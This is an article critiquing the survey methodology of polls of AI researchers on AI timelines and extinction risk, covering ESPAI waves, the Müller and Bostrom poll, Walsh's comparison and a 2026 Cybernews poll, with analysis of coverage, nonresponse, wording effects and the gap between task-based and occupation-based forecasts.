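# Survey-methodology critiques of polls of AI researchers on timelines and risk

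## What the surveys ask and where survey error comes from

Since 2012 several groups have polled artificial intelligence (AI) researchers about the long-run future of their field, mainly to learn when they expect machines to match or beat people at all work and how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It gets a lot of attention; according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the paper about the first wave was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017 worldwide.

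Journalists most often quote two of the survey's results. One is the year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of being possible, which was 2047 in the 2023 wave and 2042 in the 2024 wave. The other is the median probability of extinction or something similar, which was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 waves. AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, summarises them.

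The 2047 date for human-level AI is the year when the average of respondents' probability curves reaches 50%. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, then averaged the curves of the 1,714 people who had answered. The average could reach 50% in 2047 because nearly everyone in the field expects human-level AI that year, or because the field is split between people who expect it within fifteen years and people who expect it next century.

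Respondents in 2024 gave a median probability of 10% to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of that 10% belongs to literal extinction. The answers also varied widely. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives their quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

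### How high the bar is

ESPAI calls human-level AI "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defines it as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. In his newsletter post *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this "a very high bar" because "every task" includes physical work as well as desk work.

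A smaller random group of respondents got a question about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead. An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines could do the whole job without human help, better and more cheaply than the people now employed in it. FAOL arrives when this is true of every occupation. Here too, it is enough that someone could build the machines, even if no workplace uses them. In 2024, the forecast year for a 50% chance of FAOL was 2098, 56 years later than for HLMI, even though the two definitions sound nearly equivalent.

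Other pollsters asked about easier targets. In 2012–13, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would collectively outdo the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. All else being equal, an easier target should bring an earlier date, as Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) point out in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 wave. But Zhang and colleagues got 2060 for their easier target, and 2058 when they applied the same method to the 2016 answers about the harder one. The respondents were mostly different people and three years had passed, so this proves little, but it gives no sign that respondents paid close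 attention to the definition.

### The main polls

| Poll | When | Whom the pollsters invited | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Participants in two conferences, members of a Greek AI association, the 100 most cited AI authors | 170 | 31% |
| ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | 2015 authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (then NIPS) and ICML | 352 | 21% |
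| Zhang and colleagues | Sept.–Oct. 2019, with a corrected version in March 2020 | 2018 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 (296 in the forecasting analysis) | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–Aug. 2022 | A random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Oct. 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | Dec. 2024 | 2023 authors at six venues | 2,052 (1,580 in the analysis) | 10% |

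The six venues are five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR). The answers column excludes some respondents. Zhang and colleagues dropped most of the 228 missing respondents because they had left the forecasting questions blank. In 2024 AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

### Five kinds of error

Survey researchers sort the things that can go wrong in a poll by the stage at which they happen.

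- Coverage error comes from the sampling frame, the list from which pollsters draw the people they invite. A frame can omit people who belong to the population or include people who don't. ESPAI's frame consists of published authors, and the leading AI companies now publish less at the six venues, so their researchers are probably under-represented, as Portfolio reports from the 2024 paper.
- Sampling error is the luck of the draw when pollsters approach only part of the frame. The 2022 wave went to a randomly chosen half of the authors. The other half would have produced slightly different numbers.
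- Nonresponse error arises when the people who stay silent differ in their opinions from the people who answer. Someone may ignore the whole survey (unit nonresponse) or take it and skip a question (item nonresponse). About 85% of the working addresses in 2023 yielded no answer, and if worried researchers were keener to take part, the result tilts towards worry.
- Measurement error is the gap between what a respondent believes and what the question gets out of them. In 2023 half the sample named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. The first group's even-odds date was 17 years away and the second group's 34, although the two questions are logically equivalent.
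- Processing error creeps in after the answers have arrived, when somebody cleans, codes and combines them. AI Impacts first reported 2059 as the HLMI year from the 2022 wave. It later became 2060, because of small changes to the code and the data cleaning, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain in a footnote.

A difference of one year is harmless, but other processing decisions look stranger. Some respondents wrote "never" when the survey asked them for a date. In 2022 the team replaced these answers with the latest year that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 it entered 100 million years.

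To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gives most questions to a random part of the sample, so only 774 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 supplied a usable FAOL forecast. Readers sometimes mistake this design for item nonresponse, which means that people saw a question and skipped it. AI Impacts reports that, on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic, free-response and follow-up items. Assigning questions at random makes the estimates somewhat less precise but does not bias them.

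A bigger sample improves only precision. For a share near 50%, such as the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more, the usual 95% margin of sampling error with n answers is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). The main extinction question got 149 answers in 2022, which gives a margin of about 8 percentage points, and 1,321 in 2023, which gives a margin of 2.7. But if the sampling frame, nonresponse or question wording also shifts the share by a fixed amount b, the typical total error is √(b² + 0.25/n). If b is 10 points, the total error is 10.09 points with 1,321 answers and 10.02 points with four times as many.

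Grace and colleagues similarly warn readers not to take the narrower confidence band around their 2023 HLMI curve as a sign that researchers had come to agree. The band is narrower than in 2022 because more people answered. AI Impacts nonetheless lists size first among the survey's strengths. The larger sample is a fair reply to anyone who called the 2022 wave small, but it does not address the other four errors. For those, the group cites payment for taking part, reminders, several wordings of the same question, an invitation that does not mention risk, and test interviews in which people talked through what they thought each question meant.

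### Three uses of the same poll

How much any of this matters depends on what somebody wants the poll for.

The first use of the surveys is to count opinion, and all five errors affect it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer poll in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In ESPAI 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Opinion may have changed between the two polls, but the questions also differ and the respondents may too, so the two percentages cannot show whether it did. Counts can also complicate the impression a headline gives. In the same 2023 wave, 55% of the 671 people asked said that concerns about future AI risk stem "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from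 misunderstandings of AI research.

A second group of readers wants a forecast. VentureBeat headlined the 2023 results as a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years. A poll free of all five errors would show what AI researchers believe, but it could still mislead these readers if researchers are poor at predicting. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting, and that nobody should treat the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. They argue that the predictions are still worth hearing because researchers know the technology and how it has developed, and because averages of many noisy guesses can do fairly well in other settings. Representativeness matters less for a forecast than for a count of opinions, since an unrepresentative sample of people with good judgement would be enough if they could be identified.

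*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the ESPAI extinction question. The paper cautions that the answers are not independent judgements and probably echo the models' training data, including published expert polls. They therefore don't provide a second opinion on the experts' estimates.

The third use requires much less of the data. AI Impacts notes that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about it as a threat to human existence. Taken literally, that claim is refuted by one worried researcher. In the 2024 wave, 51% of 1,489 respondents, or about 760 people, put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. Their answers would refute the claim even if none of the invitees who didn't respond were worried. Measurement error could undermine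 the refutation if people who typed "10" meant something far smaller.

A hand-picked sample is enough to refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about one half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented among them, so the interviews can't show how common such worry is. A claim like "half the field is worried" needs a survey to support it, and the result is then subject to survey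 error.

### Who the critics are

Professional survey methodologists seem to have published very little about these polls. The better-known critics work in other fields. Oren Etzioni, who ran a rival poll in 2016, and Melanie Mitchell are computer scientists, Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communications scholar, and Hanania and Mowshowitz write newsletters. The AI Impacts FAQ answers about a dozen objections without naming anyone who made them.

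Social scientists are easier to find among the pollsters than among the critics. Baobao Zhang, who worked on the 2016 wave and led the 2019 survey, is a political scientist, and Julia Sandkühler, who shares first authorship of the article on the 2022 and 2023 waves, works in a psychology department. Critics from other fields can still be right, since anyone can learn what a sampling frame is, and a computer scientist who appears in this one may know things about it that a methodologist would miss. But the shortage of social scientists among the critics means that the polls have had little outside scrutiny from people who study surveys for a living. The peer review was also run by an AI journal, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which published the 2016, 2022 and 2023 results.

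## Who counts as an expert: the Müller and Bostrom poll of 2012–13

Measuring a poll's coverage error requires first defining the population it is meant to describe. This is hard for AI experts because they have no official register like the ones licensing bodies keep for doctors, so every pollster has had to find a substitute. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used four substitutes in their 2012–13 poll and published the results for each separately, so readers can work out how much the choice matters.

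### Four groups and one questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report that they invited two conference audiences, the members of a professional association and a list of famous authors to take part in their poll. The first audience attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. They mostly do no technical work and are often critical of claims that AI will progress easily. The second attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad ability rather than skill at one task. Müller and Bostrom organised one of these conferences and hosted the other. The professional association, the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, admits only published researchers. The famous authors were the 100 living people with the most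 AI citations in Microsoft's academic search engine, and they are older than the average academic.

Everyone got the same short web form, which asked about a machine that could match a typical person in most professions. Müller and Bostrom called this HLMI, the term ESPAI uses for a higher bar. They later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

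| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 2092 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 2073 | 24% |
| Greek association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 2097 | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 2072 | 8% |
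| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 2081 | 18% |

The means are decades later than the medians because a few respondents chose very distant years, and the form allowed any year up to 5000. It also had a box for "never", which 7 people ticked for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. If they also left them out of the medians, their median 90% date of 2075 is based on only 142 of the 170 answers. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the median to roughly the 60th percentile of those 142.

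The 170 answers also came from somewhat fewer than 170 people, because Müller and Bostrom sent one invitation to anyone who belonged to two groups and counted that person's answer in both.

### How pooling sets the weights

When pollsters pool several groups, each group counts in proportion to how many of its members answered. The AGI audience received 20% of the invitations but supplied 42% of the answers, while the Greek association received 46% of the invitations and supplied 15% of the answers. Müller and Bostrom attribute the uneven response to the fact that the conference-goers knew them and most of the others probably didn't. They could reach the Greek researchers only through a mailing list.

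In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, objected that only the poll's 29 most-cited authors were leading experts. He added that the biggest and keenest group of respondents might be predisposed to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) early.

The published means allow a check. Weighting each group's mean by its answers gives

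(43 × 2092 + 72 × 2073 + 26 × 2097 + 29 × 2072) / 170 = 2081,

which matches the published figure. Weighting by invitations gives

(88 × 2092 + 111 × 2073 + 250 × 2097 + 100 × 2072) / 549 = 2087.

Correcting for the uneven response moves the average estimate for HLMI between five and six years later, but this shift may be noise. It has a standard error of about 13 years, and almost half of the new average rests on 26 Greek answers with a standard deviation of 200 years.

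The group medians alone are not enough to calculate a reweighted median, though Müller and Bostrom put the raw answers online. But a weighted median always lies between the lowest and highest group medians, here 2040 and 2050, so the pooled date of 2040 is the earliest that any weighting of the groups could have produced. It is also the AGI audience's median. The most-cited authors, whom many readers would trust most, had a median of 2050. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists their median as 2040, apparently because someone copied the pooled figures into their row.

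Reweighting does more to the risk figures. Weighting by answers gives a 17% probability of an extremely bad outcome, a point below the published 18%, and weighting by invitations gives 12%. Adding the "on balance bad" answers, Müller and Bostrom's headline chance of about one in three becomes one in four. (The poll's results page on the PT-AI website gives slightly different pooled figures for this question, but they add up to 110%, so the published chapter is the better guide.)

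None of this makes the sample representative. Weighting by invitations treats the four lists together as the population of AI experts, which heavily overrepresents the Greek association whose members make up almost half of the lists. It also assumes that the non-respondents in each group think like those who answered. To test that assumption, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors and pressed them by personal email. Three answered, and the two from the most-cited group gave dates about 25 years before that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expect HLMI later, but three answers are too few to show much either way.

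At least one person refused to take part because of his opinions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference and a lifelong critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." The invitation asked people to answer even if they thought the exercise misguided. But it also named the book in which Bostrom would use the results, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so recipients could guess the pollsters' views.

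### No agreed list

Each of the four lists fits some view of what an expert has to know. Citation counts favour people who invented methods that others use. AGI conferences attract people who have spent time on the question in the poll. A national association includes ordinary working researchers, and a philosophy conference includes people who ask whether the goal is coherent. ESPAI's sampling frame favours authors who know current techniques but, as Portfolio notes, misses company staff who no longer publish. Someone can also know AI without having thought about its future. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one of Müller and Bostrom's respondents professes "no interest or opinion about the above questions".

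Other pollsters have defined experts differently. For a 2024 survey, the Pew Research Center defined AI experts as people in the United States who worked on AI and had written for or presented at an AI conference in the previous year or so. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* joked that such people would naturally be keen on AI. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about the chance that AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest estimates, 60–80%, came from three professors of mathematics. Whether readers take those estimates seriously or question the professors' inclusion in the poll will depend on whether they think mathematicians understand the inner workings of machine learning.

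People's opinions about AI also affect whether they join the groups being polled. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that someone who thinks AGI is far away is less likely to become a leader in AI safety. The same must be true of people who attend AGI conferences, and to a lesser extent of AI researchers in general, since anyone who thought the field hopeless would probably have chosen another. Even a response rate of 100% would not remove this selection effect.

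### Earlier polls and Walsh's comparison

Older polls with different frames are of little help in showing how much the frame matters. Müller and Bostrom describe a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. They reprint the answers as percentages, with 1% for ten years to human-level AI, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These add up to only 62%, and AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 respondents, so the figures are probably numbers of people. In that case, the median answer was fifty years, or 2022.

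It is less clear who these people were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, write that he polled participants of a lecture series at University College London. The article itself, Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), may have misled them, since he based it on lectures there.

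Two conference polls from the 2000s gave very different timelines, but they are hard to compare. At a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College with many prominent AI researchers, 41% of 123 respondents thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said never. Three years later, Seth Baum and two colleagues polled 21 people at an AGI conference, who gave AI even odds of passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing as human in conversation by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The AGI group was surely more optimistic, but it was also very small, and at least the first two of its questions were easier.

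In early 2017, Walsh put Müller and Bostrom's HLMI question to three groups: 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 roboticists, and 548 readers of an article about a poker-playing program on the news site The Conversation. The median date given for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 for the AI authors, 2065 for the roboticists and 2039 for the readers. Of 70 occupations, the readers expected machines to threaten an average of 36.5 within two decades, compared with 31.1 for the AI authors and 29.0 for the roboticists.

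Walsh noted that Müller and Bostrom's respondents, whose median forecast was 2040, had answered most like his lay readers. The AGI audience cannot fully explain this, because the other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. Dropping the AGI answers would still leave a gap of more than ten years to Walsh's AI authors. Some of that gap may come from the answer format. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year, whereas Walsh offered eight options, with none between 2050 and 2075, and interpolated. His respondents had also just classified 70 occupations, which could have reminded them how many things machines can't do. He does not report how many AI authors he invited, so readers can't tell whether enthusiasts or sceptics were more likely to respond.

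Gruetzemacher and colleagues have cleaner evidence that forecasts depend on who is polled. In 2018 they gave the same questionnaire to randomly chosen attendees of two mainstream conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and of a joint conference on human-level AI that included the annual AGI meeting. They got 164 complete responses. The conference had a statistically significant effect on all five forecasts after they controlled for respondents' job, region and gender. Attendees of the human-level AI conference expected faster progress and were less uncertain. A pollster's choice of venue can therefore change the forecast date, but these results don't show which venue's attendees have better judgement.

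### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, preprints counted as well as peer-reviewed articles. Since almost anyone can post a preprint, this population is far wider than ESPAI's, which is limited to authors at six venues. Playtech does not report how Cybernews found these people, how many it invited or what share of them answered.

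Of the respondents, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems and 15.7% wanted to suspend it for a time. The total of 54.9% is probably the "more than half" that Sandle reported. With about 100 answers, the margin of sampling error is nearly 10 percentage points, so even a random sample would be compatible with anything from 45% to 65% and could not establish that a majority of AI authors want a slowdown. Only about 22 respondents came from North America, which is too few for a useful breakdown by region.

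Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than 40% of respondents put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. In ESPAI 2024, 51% put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or higher. The gap is about as big as the sampling margin, and the sampling frame and the question both changed, so we can't conclude that researchers have become less worried.

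The poll does show that some researchers believe AGI already exists. About 23 authors of AI papers said it does, using Cybernews's definition of AGI as matching a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks. If the sample is even roughly fair, opinion on a slowdown is also divided rather than near-unanimous, but its fairness is very uncertain because the recruitment details are missing.

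### What a methodologist can judge about the frame

Someone who knows nothing about AI can see many of the faults described so far, including that the AGI audience got twice its share of the weight, that some people were counted twice, that the pollsters knew half of their groups personally, and that nobody can reconstruct Michie's list. AI Impacts similarly complains that a rival survey's authors chose the population themselves without making clear how. A good methodologist would insist on a published rule for inclusion, separate results for each group and a count of invitations. Müller and Bostrom did fairly well on all three, which is why others can recalculate their results.

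Survey methodology alone can't settle whether the AGI attendees belonged in the poll. They may have expected HLMI early because they were enthusiasts, which is also what brought them to Oxford, or because they had thought about the question for longer than the rest of the field. Both explanations fit the response rates and the dates equally well, and choosing between them requires some view of how AI progress works.

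Müller and Bostrom's question about research approaches provides some evidence relevant to such a view. In the AGI audience, 46% thought whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) would be among the biggest contributors to HLMI, while none of the most-cited authors did. Progress since then has come largely from neural networks, big datasets and faster hardware, which counts somewhat against the AGI audience. But the groups did not differ significantly on any other approach, and across all respondents cognitive science (48%) got more votes than neural networks (40%), so there is little sign that the most-cited authors foresaw this progress.

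The choice of experts has little effect on the timeline estimates, because the four groups' medians lie within ten years of each other, but it greatly changes the risk estimate. The AGI audience put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24%, and the most-cited authors put it at 8%.

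## All tasks or all occupations: the 2016 survey and its repeats

Question wording affects ESPAI's dates far more than the choice of experts affected Müller and Bostrom's. In every wave, the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL have been at least 56 years apart.

AI Impacts compares the two definitions with a split ballot. Most respondents forecast HLMI (every task), a smaller random group forecasts FAOL (every occupation), and nobody forecasts both. In 2016, 259 people answered the HLMI question and 97 answered the FAOL question. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should hold much the same beliefs, so a large difference between their answers must come from what they saw in the survey.

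Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three waves, and Portfolio.hu gives those for 2024.

| Wave | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years | Years ahead, HLMI | Years ahead, FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 45 | 122 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 38 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 24 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 18 | 74 |

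The gap in years between HLMI and FAOL has shrunk since 2022, but this doesn't show growing consistency, because both dates have come closer and the gap has grown in proportion. FAOL was 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016 and 4.1 times as far away in 2024.

The two questions also produced different trends from 2016 to 2022, when the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date 26 years later. Much of that may be noise, since the FAOL question drew only 97 and 202 answers in those surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, both waits roughly halved, from 38 years to 18 for HLMI and from 142 to 74 for FAOL. Both results support the "sooner" in the title of AI Impacts' report on the 2024 wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

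The gap doesn't come from fitting and averaging curves, because it is just as plain in the raw answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulated those for 2023. Among respondents who had to name a date, the median for even odds was 20 years ahead for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among those who had to give the probability for 20 years ahead, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. An FAOL respondent had to be at the 85th percentile to give the 30% that was the middle HLMI answer. (Adamczewski would merge the two questions into one curve, partly because he found that papers citing the survey mostly report HLMI alone.)

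### Why the order is odd

Suppose that every occupation consists of tasks. In the year when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every part of every occupation, so FAOL has arrived too. It may have arrived earlier, since some tasks are nobody's job. Call the two arrival years H and F. Then F ≤ H, and for any year t

P(F ≤ t) ≥ P(H ≤ t).

The FAOL curve should therefore lie on or above the HLMI curve, so it should reach 50% no later. The wording also makes FAOL a little easier to meet, because it requires only that machines "could be built" for each occupation, while HLMI requires that machines "can accomplish" every task.

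This argument holds only if doing all the tasks in a job amounts to doing the job. Three machines might each do one of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply, such as reading scans, stitching or talking to the family, but a hospital that bought all three could still pay more than it pays a surgeon. On a strict reading, "every task" includes coordinating the machines. But respondents may not read the phrase so strictly, and Grace and colleagues concede that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable.

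It is hard to explain a gap of 56 years this way, let alone 104. Someone would have to believe that after machines outdid people at every task, including engineering, it would take another half century to combine them into a system that could do a surgeon's job, even though the machines would also be better than people at working out how to combine them.

However, each respondent gave a date for only HLMI or FAOL, so no individual contradicted themselves. A researcher who gave 2042 for HLMI might have said 2040 for FAOL if AI Impacts had asked. Or she might have said 2090, then corrected one of the dates on seeing both definitions side by side. The split ballot shows that the group's answer depends heavily on which question is asked, but not how many researchers hold incoherent beliefs or which of the two dates they would keep if they had to choose.

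Respondents give dates for the automation of four particular jobs, including AI researcher, before giving a date for FAOL. There is one hint of incoherence among people who answered both questions. In 2016, according to the paper on that wave by Grace and colleagues, people with Asian undergraduate degrees put FAOL 104 years away and the automation of AI researchers 109 years away, even though FAOL requires that every occupation can be automated. This group was probably about 30 people and the difference is five years, so a few skipped answers or poorly fitting curves could explain it.

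### Disruption, adoption and physical work

The two question sets differ in more than their definitions. Grace and colleagues list four possible reasons for the gap and write that they don't know which is right. Their published survey data can narrow the list.

One possibility is the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, which comes only with the HLMI question. People who expect a war or a collapse should ignore it when they forecast HLMI and include it when they forecast FAOL. But the disruption would have to be very likely. In Adamczewski's rerun of the published method on the 2023 data, the average FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, while the HLMI curve has already passed 50% in 2047. If respondents thought the two events equally close in an undisturbed world, and q is the chance that the world stays undisturbed until 2051, then

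0.20 ≥ 0.50 × q, so q ≤ 0.40.

Respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption that would stop AI progress within 28 years. This bound assumes they all have the same q, but it is a fair guide. The 2016 answers are evidence against such pessimism. The FAOL group also dated the four jobs without the instruction, and gave even odds that machines could replace surgeons by 2053, so they can't have put the chance of progress stopping before then much above 50%.

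Respondents may instead have forecast when employers will actually replace people, although the instructions rule this out. Grace and colleagues suspected this after testing the questions on people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, mistakenly describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If people who study forecasts professionally can misread FAOL this way, some respondents in a 16-minute survey surely did too.

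The dates for individual jobs suggest that this misreading explains only a small part of the gap. In 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027 and work in retail by 2031. If they added a delay for adoption, it was at most 11 years for truck drivers, because a longer delay would mean the technology already existed in 2016. Surgery is among the most heavily regulated kinds of work, yet the date for surgeons was 2053, eight years before HLMI. An adoption delay could explain the 77-year gap only if it were several times longer for some other job than for surgeons.

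The word "task" may also suggest desk work, while "occupation" brings plumbers and nurses to mind. Respondents would then date HLMI early because they overlooked manual work. But in 2023 they didn't expect manual work to delay machines for long. They gave even odds that machines could fold laundry within 10 years and wire a new house within 17, both sooner than the 24 years they gave for HLMI. They expected writing a good machine-learning paper (19 years) and proving publishable theorems (22 years) to take longer than wiring a house.

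Respondents in the FAOL group also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. AI Impacts sorted their answers into standard job families. Computer and mathematical work was the most common (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Of these, only healthcare involves much physical handling. Some manual jobs are harder than wiring a house, so the "task" reading may have had some effect, but the people who gave the late dates were mostly not thinking of manual jobs.

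### The questions about particular jobs

The remaining difference is that the FAOL group first answers a series of questions that the HLMI group skips. These cover truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and then an occupation that respondents expect to be among the last to be automated.

In 2016 respondents dated the first three jobs before HLMI but AI researchers long after it. Those with North American degrees put HLMI 74 years away, AI researchers 124 and FAOL 169. For those with Asian degrees the figures were 30, 109 and 104. So most of the gap in Asia and about half of it in North America was already present before respondents reached the FAOL question. The difficulty of imagining *all* occupations therefore can't fully explain the gap, since asking about a single one produced dates 50 to 79 years later than "every task". Respondents also found this job hard to date.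 In 2023, almost 10% of those asked to name a year skipped the AI researcher question, the highest rate in the survey.

Two well-known findings from psychology and survey research bear on this. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support s, meaning how much evidence for it comes to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

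P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People usually judge an event more likely when its description is broken into named parts. They tend to rate "a car crash, a fall, a fire, a drowning or some other accident" as more likely than "an accident", although both cover exactly the same cases, because the longer description brings more cases to mind.

For a forecast for 2050, the alternative to "every occupation is automatable" is "at least one occupation isn't". Someone who has just thought about surgeons and AI researchers, and then named a job they expect to be automated even later, has specific examples of this alternative in mind. Someone who gets the HLMI question has only the vague thought that some task might be left over. Support theory therefore predicts a lower probability for FAOL at any given date, and so a later date for even odds, which is what the survey finds. It doesn't predict the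 size of the effect. To lower an HLMI-like 50% to 20%, the job questions would have to quadruple the support for the alternative, since 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

Tversky and Koehler's theory is about how people describe the event they are judging, whereas in ESPAI the details come from earlier questions. Survey researchers have long known that earlier questions also affect answers. In a 1948 American experiment, about twice as many people were willing to let communist reporters into the United States if the interviewer had first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American ones. Earlier questions bring considerations to mind, and people like their answers to be consistent. In the FAOL block, respondents also have a logical reason to be consistent, because anyone who has just dated the automation of AI researchers to 2100 would contradict themselves by putting FAOL in 2060.

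The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this account. For respondents who were asked to name a year, Grace and colleagues compared the average dates for a 50% chance of automation, leaving out the most extreme answers. The date for truck drivers hardly moved, while the dates for retail salespeople and surgeons came three and six years closer. The dates for AI researchers, the last occupation and FAOL came 22, 32 and 38 years closer. FAOL moved with the hardest jobs, as it would if respondents dated it by the hardest job they had thought of. That is a reasonable way to answer, but the HLMI question doesn't prompt respondents to do the same.

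The task questions, which don't mention occupations, produced a similar pattern. In 2023 the aggregate forecast put one concrete, difficult task, solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, but put HLMI, which covers every task, 24 years away. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since machines could outperform people at every task and still fail to solve problems that people have also failed to solve.

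Adamczewski also points out that in the 2023 answers, the probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. The HLMI answers don't split this sharply at any date. Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so if the field had two camps with settled views on automation, both would have appeared in both groups. The clusters therefore probably come from something in the FAOL question set. Perhaps only some respondents think of a job that machines won't manage for centuries, although two different readings of "automatable" would produce the same clusters.

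Few respondents said that FAOL would never come. The mean answer for when FAOL would have a 50% chance of arriving was 784,000 years. "Never" was counted as 100 million years, so even if "never" answers accounted for the entire mean, fewer than 1% of the respondents asked to name a date could have given that answer.

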